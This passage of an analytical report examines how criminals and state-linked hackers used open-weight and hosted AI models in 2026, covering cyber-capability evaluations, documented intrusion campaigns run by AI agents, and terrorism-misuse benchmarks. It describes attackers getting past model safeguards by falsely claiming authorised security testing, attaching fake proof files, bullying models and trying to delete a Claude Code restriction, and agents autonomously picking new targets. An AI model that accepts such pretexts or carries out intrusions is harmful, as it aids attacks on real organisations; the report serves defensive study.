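Advertised services probably understate criminals' use of open-weight models, since criminals can download the models for free instead of buying a service. ReliaQuest's review of forum discussions in mid-2026 found a growing preference for uncensored open-weight models among users tired of jailbreaks that kept failing. These users gave up some quality for a model that behaved predictably and ran on their own machines. Ciancaglini and Sancho of Trend Micro had reported in January that criminals still relied on commercial models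 because local ones were weaker. The two reports are compatible because Trend Micro mainly described what sellers offer, while ReliaQuest described what forum users recommend to each other. Open-weight models also improved between the two reports.

Stripped models are now also sold openly. *Gizmodo* reported in September 2026 that a start-up in Palo Alto was selling access to a stripped version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model released the month before. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* says the company still blocks text about child sexual abuse and self-harm. According to SC Media, its co-founder presents the service as a tool for defenders. Criminals could presumably use it too, and would then have less reason to risk paying a stranger on a hacking forum.

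## What open-weight models can do in cyberattacks

Criminals who switch from hosted products to open-weight models usually have to accept a weaker model. During 2026, government institutes and companies measured the gap by giving models hacking tasks in isolated test environments. In July, the leading open-weight models performed like closed models released several months earlier, and two of the open-weight models failed to build a complete attack on any of 41 known software flaws. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model released in August, built complete attacks on several of them.

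### Short tasks and simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking abilities of leading models since 2023. One of the two tests it uses is a set of short tasks that each require a particular skill, such as breaking a cipher or working out what an unfamiliar program does. AISI grades the tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. Its July 2026 study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, used 70 of these tasks. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security background, 25 require one to three years in the field, 19 require three to ten years, and eight require more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task.

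The other test is the cyber range, a simulated network on which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with a foothold in the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per run. AISI averages the number of steps completed over ten runs. A range tests planning and persistence as well as technical skill, so when a model stalls, AISI can't tell which of these it lacked.

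Several testers also use ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software. ExploitBench gives the model 41 known flaws in one component of Google's Chrome browser, runs the code the model writes, and grades how much control that code gains. The lowest levels require little more than triggering the flaw. At the highest level, which counts here as a complete exploit, the attacker can run any code on the target.

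### The gap in July 2026

AISI tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, at all four difficulty levels. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the range, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released a little under seven months earlier. AISI estimated that open-weight models now lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

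That estimate understates DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on "The Last Ones", one of AISI's cyber ranges. V4-Pro did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the strongest closed models for hacking, so V4-Pro must have been more than seven months behind those models. AISI gives its cyber ranges less weight than its short tasks because it has far fewer of them.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result for GLM-5.2. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's hacking ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 was well behind Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both already on public sale, at least at building exploits. It earned 21% of the available points on ExploitBench, against 38% for Opus 4.8 and 41% for GPT-5.5. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI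 hacking threat* (2026) had reported in June that GLM-5.2 rivalled those two models as an agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with tools.

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which was released in July. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, it reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average. GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best US models averaged 28.5 steps. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 built no complete exploits in 41 tasks, while the best US models averaged 20. The institutes had switched off the US models' external filters to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers could not have got the same results.

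Kimi K3 completed the whole range in one of its ten runs. This shows that a model anyone can download can attack a small, weakly defended network without help once it has a way in. Ten runs give only a very rough estimate of how often it would succeed. If the runs are independent and equally likely to succeed, the 95% confidence interval (Clopper–Pearson) for the success rate is about 0.25% to 44.5%. An attacker would need about 400 runs on average for one success at the low end of that interval, and two or three at the high end.

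Small samples make the closed models' scores uncertain too. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed the same range in two of ten runs, statistically indistinguishable from Kimi K3's one. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six, and the interval for that result runs from 26% to 88%. The average number of steps is a better guide because it uses all ten runs, and on that measure Kimi K3 was clearly behind the best. The gap on ExploitBench, none against 20, is even more certain.

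### GLM-5.3 and complete exploits

On October 2, 2026, Japan's AI Safety Institute reported, based on GLM-5.2, that advanced exploit-building had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. Four weeks later, it published a follow-up on GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai had released in August after a two-week delay for safety testing. GLM-5.3 built seven complete exploits and scored an average of 8.34 points out of 16, compared with 3.37 for GLM-5.2 and 5.22 for Opus 4.8 (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

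Anthropic had reached a similar conclusion in September in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own, and had given it only to selected defenders because of this ability. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. In a second test of 100 tasks on other software, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both scored zero. The differences between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview in both tests are small enough that they could be due to chance.

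| Tester (2026) | Model | ExploitBench points | Complete exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI and CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 24% | 0 of 41 |
| | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 32% | 0 of 41 |
| | Best US models (closed) | 76% | 20 of 41 on average |
| Anthropic, September | GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | not given | 50 of 410 |
| | Mythos Preview (closed) | not given | 56 of 410 |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, October | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 21% | 0 of 41 |
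| | Opus 4.8 (closed) | 33% | 0 or 1 of 41 |
| | GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 52% | 7 of 41 |

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and keeps its own weights private, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that an open-weight rival is dangerous. But the Japanese institute has no such interest, and the 17% success rate it reported is close to Anthropic's 12%. CAISI gave GLM-5.3 a score of about 9.8 points, higher than the Japanese institute's, though CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task and the institute allowed only one.

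The comparison with Mythos Preview also makes GLM-5.3 look closer to the best models than it was. By July, the best US models were building complete exploits for about half of the tasks in the joint test, while Mythos Preview did so in roughly one in seven attempts in Anthropic's test. The two tests were set up differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

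GLM-5.3 looks weaker again at long attacks. The security company Irregular tested it on 13 scenarios based on real incidents, in which each stage of the attack depends on the previous one. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular first saw this kind of progress in a closed model with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios, though in a somewhat different test.

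### How to read a lag in months

A lag in months between release dates represents a larger gap in ability when closed models are improving faster. AISI tracks their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete with 80% reliability, measured in human working time. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months.

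AISI's estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed models have midpoints of eight months for 2025 and 5.5 months for July 2026. If open-weight models follow the same curve as closed models with a delay, an eight-month lag at the older rate means that closed models could handle tasks twice as long. A 5.5-month lag at the newer rate of one doubling every 4.7 months means tasks about 2.25 times as long. The lag shrank by almost a third, while the difference in ability stayed about the same or grew slightly. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, improved even faster than the newer rate, so the difference between them and GLM-5.2 was probably larger still.

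The estimated lag also depends on the test. AISI put DeepSeek V4-Pro five months behind on short hacking tasks, while CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind across all subjects. CAISI also found a smaller lag for GLM-5.2 in hacking (four months) than overall (six months).

AISI described the lag as preparation time. Defenders with access to the strongest closed models can use them to find and repair flaws before attackers have equally capable models without safeguards. Anthropic's selected partners, for example, found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview, according to Fasano and colleagues. In July, AISI could not say whether open-weight models would make the same jump in ability as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Within five months, GLM-5.3 had roughly caught up with Mythos Preview at building exploits, so the lag helped only organisations that had repaired their systems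 by then.

The US government estimated that GLM-5.3 was around four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne. The lag for GLM-5.2 was similar, so the 2026 tests do not show open-weight models steadily catching up. Each estimate gives the lag at the date of the assessment, and the lag then grows by a month every month until a better open-weight model comes out. By early December, an attacker who relied on GLM-5.3 was using abilities that closed models had reached about seven months earlier.

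### What an attempt costs

Open-weight models are considerably cheaper to use. AISI calculated that a full run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models elsewhere, so the true costs may differ. An attacker with private hardware would pay for machines and electricity instead.

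An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help if failure is partly due to chance, but they achieve little if the model gets stuck at the same point every time because it lacks some skill.

In the Japanese tests, GLM-5.3 needed more tokens than Opus 4.8 to reach the lowest scoring level, but its tokens were cheaper, so reaching that level cost $3.70 on average, against $7.26 for Opus 4.8. All 41 tasks together cost about $679 and took 74 hours. That is about $97 for each of the seven complete exploits, including the cost of failed attempts.

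Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3* (2026) gives a lower figure from Anthropic's study, $20.40 for a reliable attack on Chrome built by a lighter version of GLM-5.3. Le Fil IA publishes AI-written summaries without human review, so the figure needs some caution, and the price of one success leaves out any failed attempts. Even at $97, computing costs would not deter many criminals. Knowing which systems to attack, and getting into them, probably matters more.

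### From a test to a real network

AISI's ranges have no defenders to watch the network or shut out an intruder, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. The designers also made sure that a route to the goal exists, which a real attacker cannot count on. A model that needs dozens of attempts can make them on a range, but on a guarded network the first failed attempt that sets off an alarm might end the attack. Completing a range is therefore much better evidence that a model could attack a small business with neglected security than that it could attack a bank.

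The exploit tests have similar limits. In the Japanese tests, the Chrome component ran on its own, without the browser's other protections, so a complete exploit there would not be enough to take over someone's computer. The flaws were also public, and GLM-5.3 may have seen analyses or exploits for them in training. Irregular found signs of such memorization in a separate test, where the model had to find flaws that researchers had planted in published code. Memorized code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. In some of them it only supported a finding the model had already made, but knowing the original code is an advantage the model would not have against a company's private software.

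One result in Anthropic's study is harder to explain by memory. A researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of supervision. Vonk reports that the model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack that could read a visitor's files. This was a single session, and the researcher was an expert who chose the target, so the result does not show that a novice could do the same.

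Other features of the tests make open-weight models look weaker than they might be in an attacker's hands. AISI did not tune the models or adapt its software to them, and it thinks its results slightly underestimate their abilities. The effect was much larger in the Japanese institute's tests, where GLM-5.3 at first averaged only 0.61 points, well below its predecessor. The institute found from the logs that the model had never submitted any code for scoring in 32 of the 41 tasks. After staff changed three settings in the software that passes information to and from the model, the average rose to 8.34. The institute warns that a model may have an ability that a test fails to find, because users can change the tools and information they give an open-weight model.

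Testers mostly used the models as released. CAISI says it tested no versions with their safeguards removed, and Irregular used the official weights of GLM-5.3. Removing the safeguards would probably have made little difference to the scores, because the models rarely refused. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint tests. When GLM-5.3 had reason to refuse, Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple methods. The same methods failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. An attacker may therefore not need a copy with the safeguards removed to build exploits, though having one would save some effort.

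The results are also weak evidence about most of the stripped models in circulation, which are far smaller. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters. Even compressed to 4 bits each, the parameters take up about 160 gigabytes, too much for an ordinary laptop. Attackers who want the abilities measured here have to rent or buy more powerful hardware, or use an inference provider that can see their requests.

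### Why attack skills are hard to leave out

It is hard for a developer to publish a model that programs well but cannot carry out cyberattacks, because much of the work is the same. Programmers have to find a flaw before they can repair it, and security teams often build an exploit to check whether a flaw is serious. Moving through a simulated network takes scripting, debugging and knowledge of how systems are run, which ordinary administrators also need.

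GLM-5.3 improved at both programming and hacking in one release. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that it ranked second on a benchmark of difficult software projects, up from fifth for GLM-5.2. Z.ai called its hacking abilities "emergent", which suggests that they were a by-product of better programming. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company also trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments.

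A model can be somewhat better or worse at hacking than at other tasks. Kimi K3 did much better on general benchmarks than on exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests a reason, based on a US official's accusation that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's models. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would have contained little about exploits. Nobody has tested this explanation, and Moonshot may instead have put less effort into security training. By contrast, CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 at hacking but significantly worse on a private test of software engineering.

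Finding flaws is probably harder to separate from ordinary programming than building complete exploits is. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Mythos Preview could find complex vulnerabilities, but its ability to turn them into complete attacks worried Anthropic more. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but was well short of the best closed models at building exploits. A developer could perhaps leave out training on building exploits and still have a model useful for repairing flaws. But defenders would lose a way to check which flaws matter, and someone with the weights and enough expertise might be able to add the missing training.

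The same overlap complicates teaching a model to refuse harmful requests. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that Z.ai designed GLM-5.3's safeguards to distinguish attacks from bug fixing, teaching and authorised testing. The wording of a request often does not reveal its purpose. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of thirty requests with a plainly malicious purpose, but none of ten that asked for a working exploit without stating a purpose.

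## What attackers have been seen doing with open-weight models

Attackers have used open-weight models in real break-ins since at least 2025. The best-documented cases date from 2026, when security companies found attackers using DeepSeek's models against foreign ministries and health-care organisations, often together with hosted products such as Claude. None of these cases clearly involved a model with its safeguards removed. Most of the attackers either persuaded a model that the hacking was authorised or chose one that rarely refused.

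### Two cases from 2025

In February 2025, a month after DeepSeek released its R1 model, *DeepSeek Is a Win for Chinese Hackers* (Uren, 2025) predicted that the company's models would give Chinese cyber spies a home-grown capability. The first well-documented case involved a Chinese model and apparently Russian spies. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported that someone had emailed malware to Ukrainian government bodies. It linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence.

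The malware sent written requests over the internet, through Hugging Face, to one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models and ran the commands that came back. The commands gathered information about the computer and collected documents. CERT-UA could identify the model because the model's name was in the malware's code.

APT28 did not need a model with its safeguards removed, because its requests resembled an ordinary administrator's. The group could also have written the commands in advance, although commands that a model writes afresh each time may be harder for antivirus software to recognise. By using Hugging Face's service, the group gave up the privacy that attracts attackers to open weights, because the company could block the accounts behind the requests.

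A month later the Slovak security company ESET announced what it called the first known ransomware powered by AI. The program, PromptLock, used the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models to write its scripts as it ran. ESET had found it on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for scanning, but had seen no attacks using it and thought it might be a proof of concept. In early September researchers at New York University said they had built PromptLock to study whether such ransomware was feasible, and had uploaded it to VirusTotal while testing it. It is therefore not evidence that criminals were using open-weight models.

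### An agent left to work alone

By 2026 attackers were using models as agents. On July 30, Unit 42 described a Chinese-speaking person in Zhuhai who ran a DeepSeek model through Hermes Agent, an open-source program for AI agents, and controlled it over Telegram. According to UT Austin's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, the attacker sent the agent one instruction and left. When its first attempt failed, the agent looked up other known software flaws, weighed their severity against how widely people used the software, and picked a new target.

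Poireault (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*, lists three automated attacks by the agent, all of which failed because the target required a login. The attacker had more success by hand. Ampcus Cyber's *Chinese-Speaking Actor Uses DeepSeek and Hermes Agent for Autonomous Cyberattacks* reports that three organisations lost data this way and that the attacker ran commands at eleven others. Poireault still describes the impact as limited because the attacker did not gain full control of any intended target.

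Unit 42's Andy Piazza said that AI had let the attacker "dramatically increase the speed and scale" of the campaign. This is convincing for the search for targets and flaws, which the agent did without help, but less so for the break-ins, because the successful ones were manual. Piazza is mainly concerned about how such attacks will develop, as the attacker kept refining the tools, and the recorded session dates from May, before more capable open-weight models came out.

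The attacker had also set up four other Chinese models, tried OpenAI's Codex on exploit code, and used Anthropic's Claude Code for little more than testing connections. Piazza thinks the attacker was comparing products. Poireault doesn't mention DeepSeek refusing any requests or anyone changing its weights, so its safeguards seem not to have been much of an obstacle.

### The claim that attacks doubled

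In August 2026 the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 said that hacking groups affiliated with the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine tasks to AI and using it to develop malware. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, reports that TeamT5 obtained scripts and logs in which these groups used DeepSeek at several stages of their operations.

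The individual examples are more modest. One group used DeepSeek to write exploit code, and another used a Chinese model, probably DeepSeek, to attack a Taiwanese company's email system. A third used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains, both of which hackers could do with simple scripts long before language models existed.

The doubling comes from a before-and-after comparison, so it is weak evidence that AI caused the increase. Other changes over the same months, such as new orders from the state or better software from contractors, could explain part of it. The same article describes one such contractor, a start-up of about ten people whose customers included at least four hacking groups. They paid between 300,000 and 500,000 yuan ($44,500 to $74,000) for its software. A few sales like that might increase the number of attacks even if nobody used a language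 model.

TeamT5 may also have become better at noticing these groups, since hackers who work with AI agents leave scripts and logs behind. The article also does not explain what TeamT5 counts as an attack. If AI makes it easier to probe a target, attempts could double while successful break-ins hardly increase. The attacker in Unit 42's case made several automated attempts and gained nothing from them. Comparing these groups with similar ones that had not adopted AI would give much better evidence, as would counting each group's successful break-ins before and after it started using a model.

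Even if AI caused the increase, the models involved may not have been open-weight. TeamT5 could not always identify the model, and Chinese hackers also used closed American models. One group posed as an engineer running security tests to get Claude Code to help it move around inside a Taiwanese technology company's systems. CyCraft, another security firm, found that the start-up had asked ChatGPT about decrypting an employee's Signal messages, taken from a computer at a Western think tank.

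Charles Li, TeamT5's chief analyst, said that Chinese hackers prefer DeepSeek because it is fairly powerful and has "very low cyber guardrails". Western models are also popular, he said, but their safeguards take much more effort to get around. TeamT5 had recorded no incidents involving Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model that is more capable than DeepSeek's but, in its view, too expensive for hackers to run.

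### Four groups and their open servers

The most detailed evidence came in October 2026 from the security company CrowdStrike, which examined the AI systems of four hacking groups active between May and August. The groups had left these systems openly accessible on web servers, so the researchers could analyse what the groups had done and which models they had used. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises an article in WIRED, reports that the groups mostly used versions of Claude but also used DeepSeek's open-weight models.

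A group that worked in Spanish and English attacked health care in Argentina and broke into at least 15 organisations. CrowdStrike saw evidence that the group stole login details and medical records from at least one of them. The group used Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. A Claude Code agent directed each step of an attack, and a second agent carried it out.

A Chinese-speaking group broke into government systems in Brazil and Colombia and targeted private organisations in Brazil and the United States, in fields from biotechnology to travel. It mainly used Claude Opus 4.8, with some use of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek Chat. Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled companies from its services, and the group reached Claude through an intermediary in China, with other AI tools as a fallback. Its agents scouted a target, a person chose what to do next, and Claude Code then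 attacked by itself.

The other two groups were less skilled. One worked in Russian and seemed to be after money. The other worked in Indonesian and was the least sophisticated of the four, but still got into several Indonesian government domains, one in Bangladesh and some private organisations. Both used simple, publicly available harnesses, which are the programs that connect a model to tools and keep it working on a task. Geller (2026), in *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*, reports that CrowdStrike considers the budget for tokens a bigger barrier to running such a campaign on a large scale than engineering complexity. The company expects low-skilled hackers to become considerably more dangerous over the next year.

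All four groups got around the models' safeguards, mostly by claiming that the hacking was authorised security testing. They often added files meant to prove it. The more skilled groups prepared these stories carefully, while the less skilled ones sometimes just tried to bully the model into accepting them. The Chinese-speaking group also tried to delete a standing instruction that limits Claude Code to authorised tests. That instruction is outside the model itself, whose weights stayed with Anthropic.

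It is unclear how much DeepSeek contributed. Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on hacking groups, said the groups used several models to exploit differences in their safeguards, which exist even between models from the same company. A second model is useful when the first refuses, and it can also save money. Meyers noted that legitimate users also give as much work as possible to older, cheaper models. But Claude directed the Argentine attacks and did most of the work in the Chinese-speaking group's, so both campaigns would probably have been possible without any open-weight model.

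The attacks involved no new exploits. The groups used AI to quickly find many organisations with familiar, preventable weaknesses, and people did some of the early probing themselves. The groups almost always used older models, so the delay before open-weight models match the best closed ones may do very little to protect organisations that have left known flaws unfixed for years.

### Attacks in October 2026

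Two more of CrowdStrike's cases involve ARTEX, an open-source set of AI agents for testing network security. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) describes an attacker who stole data from financial institutions. Researchers found records of Claude Code sessions in the attacker's open directories, so the agents ran at least partly on Claude.

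The second ARTEX case relied mainly on DeepSeek. CrowdStrike attributes it to a China-linked group it calls Vapor Panda, and recovered transcripts of the agents' work from a server the group had intermittently left exposed. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the group targeted more than 200 organisations, though it broke into fewer. Over 11 days from October 17, attacks from this server targeted organisations in at least 14 countries. The group got deep into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, probably broke into a third, and compromised an interior ministry in the Middle East. No government or victim has publicly confirmed the findings.

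*ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) stresses that a person directed the agents, which shared information and tried another route when they were blocked. In one break-in, the agents read about 1.4 billion tokens for planning alone, 14 times what AISI allows for a whole run on its simulated network. DeepSeek's low price matters a good deal at that volume.

A third October campaign is the closest publicly known case to an attack with a modified open-weight model. *Apereo hacks show how hard an experienced hacker can go* (2026), a CyberScoop article, reports that one attacker broke into a US logistics company, a US insurer and a multinational insurer between October 4 and 9. All three companies used the same open-source login software, and the attacker probably exploited the same flaw each time. CrowdStrike has moderate confidence that the attacker used a custom version of Z.ai's GLM.

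The agents worked in intense bursts, and between bursts the attacker studied the stolen data and repaired tools that had failed. Each break-in went better than the one before. In the third, the attacker worked out how the company encrypted its login details, took over more accounts, and stole passwords and security keys in a 74-minute session. Meyers found this more worrying than a fully automatic attack, because a skilled person was adding knowledge that the agents lacked. That person's contribution is also a reason not to attribute the results entirely to the model.

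A "custom" model could be one fine-tuned to stop refusing, one fine-tuned to hack better, or the ordinary model with special instructions. The article does not mention that anyone had removed the model's safeguards.

### Open weights on rented machines

Several of these attackers seem to have used open-weight models through someone else's service. APT28's malware used Hugging Face. The Chinese-speaking group in CrowdStrike's October report used DeepSeek Chat, a name DeepSeek has given to the model on its own hosted service. The attacker Unit 42 described exposed files containing API keys, which are passwords that software uses to access a hosted service. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) refers to "DeepSeek and another commercial LLM", which suggests, but does not prove, that VAPOR PANDA also used a paid service.

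Attackers who rent access to a model avoid buying hardware, but the company that runs the model can see their requests. These cases therefore resemble misuse of hosted products more than misuse of private copies. APT28 still benefited from the release of open weights, because Hugging Face's service could offer Qwen only after Alibaba had published them. When attackers use DeepSeek's own service, its weak safeguards probably matter more than the availability of its weights. However, TeamT5 lists the ability to customise DeepSeek as one reason for its popularity, so some groups may well run their own altered copies.

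The attackers had little reason to look for a model with its safeguards removed. They got past Claude's safeguards, which are stricter than DeepSeek's, by falsely claiming to be doing authorised testing, and most such models in circulation are too small to direct a long attack. This could change if hosted products become harder to fool.

### Attackers whom researchers don't see

Researchers know about most of these cases because the attackers made a mistake. In Unit 42's case, the attacker's AI agent started a file server in its own home directory, which exposed its settings, attack scripts and session logs to anyone who looked. Paganini (2026), in *AI Runs the Hack*, notes that the researchers saw the operation only because of this. CrowdStrike's four groups, Vapor Panda and the attacker in South Korea also left files or servers open, and CyCraft learned about the start-up from thousands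 of screenshots on a public shared drive.

Investigators who have only the victim's side of an attack can see the commands sent to the network, but they can rarely tell which model wrote them. When an attacker misuses a hosted model, the company that runs it also has a record. An attacker who runs a model privately and secures the server gives investigators no such record, so the public record probably underrepresents careful attackers and privately run models.

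The exposed servers still provide evidence about how common stripped models are, because a careless attacker who ran one would have exposed that too. Seven attackers in these cases left their own systems open: CrowdStrike's four groups, Unit 42's attacker, Vapor Panda and the attacker in South Korea. The published accounts don't describe a stripped model in any of the seven cases. If a third of all such attackers used one, the chance of finding none among seven picked at random would be about 6%. If only a tenth did, the chance would be 48%. The cases are therefore evidence against stripped models already being the usual tool for breaking into networks, but they are consistent with one attacker in ten using them. Careful attackers may also prefer private models more than careless ones do, so the true share could be higher than these seven cases suggest.

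The sample is also narrow because most of these attackers were reported by one company, CrowdStrike, which sells protection against them, and nearly all the cases are network break-ins. A fraudster who writes scam emails at home using a model with its safeguards removed leaves no server to find, and the emails do not show which model wrote them.

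## Information for chemical, biological and explosive weapons

It is harder to find out whether models stripped of their safeguards help people build weapons than whether they help hackers. Investigators sometimes recover a hacker's files from an exposed server, but most of the evidence on weapons comes from testing which requests models will answer. In these tests, stripped models refused almost no requests, and some models gave accurate instructions for explosives. The tests show much less about whether models help people build chemical or biological weapons, because building one takes more than good instructions.

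### Measuring uplift

The cheapest way to estimate uplift is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a method for scoring the answers. For example, Peterson, Danfora and colleagues (2025) piloted one on bacterial threats. Testers can run a benchmark on every new model, but it measures the quality of the answers, not what a person manages to do with them.

Researchers can estimate how much a model would help an attacker by running a trial with novices. They randomly give some participants a model and others only web search, set everyone the same harmless laboratory task, and compare how many in each group finish it. Such trials take months, so the models may be out of date by the time the results appear. Volunteers may also be less persistent than someone planning an attack.

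With either method, the answer depends on what the person would otherwise have used. Suppose, with invented numbers, that out of 100 novices, 10 can complete a task with a web search, 28 with the best stripped model already online, 30 with a newly released model, and 60 with an expert's help. The new model triples the number who succeed compared with web search, but adds only two people compared with the older stripped model. A group that already has a willing expert gains little from either model.

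The right baseline for comparison depends on the question. Web search is the right one for measuring how much AI has changed the threat, and models already online are the right one for measuring marginal risk. Hosted products belong in the baseline too, since people can sometimes get past their safeguards. In covert tests for the US Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), investigators got viable attack plans from widely used AI platforms.

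### The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark

Tech Against Terrorism, the organisation that Hadley directs, published the pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark on July 1, 2026. The organisation listed 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism and tested 27 models on 26 of them. Of these models, 23 were open-weight, including two that other people had stripped of their safeguards and posted publicly.

According to Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), 57% of the nearly 2,500 answers were full refusals. Another 15% began with a refusal but then supplied the content. About a third of all answers gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. If the full refusals gave no such help, roughly three-quarters of the other answers did.

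The two models with their safeguards removed complied with almost every request, but most of the usable help came from other models. If every model received the same number of questions, those two produced only about 7% of all answers, and the other models produced more than three-quarters of the helpful ones. Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, while the two models without safeguards and two models from Mistral ranked lowest. How well a developer had trained its model to refuse mattered more than whether it had published the weights, unless someone had removed that training.

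The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about improvised chemical weapons, edged weapons or acquiring firearms. Removing the safeguards therefore makes the biggest difference to requests about explosives, since an attacker could often get an answer on the other subjects from a model that still has them.

The testers had an AI agent run equivalent web searches and collect what a competent person could find in a similar time, then graded how far each model's answer went beyond those results. Hadley reports that 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public sources. Nine models gave technically accurate content that an attacker could act on, including instructions for making explosives.

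The nine models are more worrying than the fifteen, because an answer can go beyond a web search and still be wrong or too vague to use. Only four of the models tested were hosted products, so at least five of the nine were open-weight, and at least three of those still had their safeguards.

However, the count includes any model that gave at least one such answer, so it does not measure how often a model gave such help. It also combines weapons that differ greatly in how hard they are to make. A model could be among the nine because of explosives alone, so the result is weak evidence about biological weapons.

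Hadley calls the pilot's figures lower bounds because the testers asked single questions in English and never rephrased a request after a refusal. That is reasonable for the models' willingness to help, since a persistent user would get more answers. The figures are less certain to be lower bounds on uplift, because someone who spent weeks searching might find more than the agent did, and nobody tested whether a novice could follow the answers.

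### The larger test in October

Tech Against Terrorism later tested more than 130 models on hundreds of requests. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) reports that three in five failed. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave even one complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. A model could therefore fail after refusing all but one of several hundred requests, so the failure rate does not show how often models help. The strict rule still makes sense for a safety test, because an attacker may need only one good answer.

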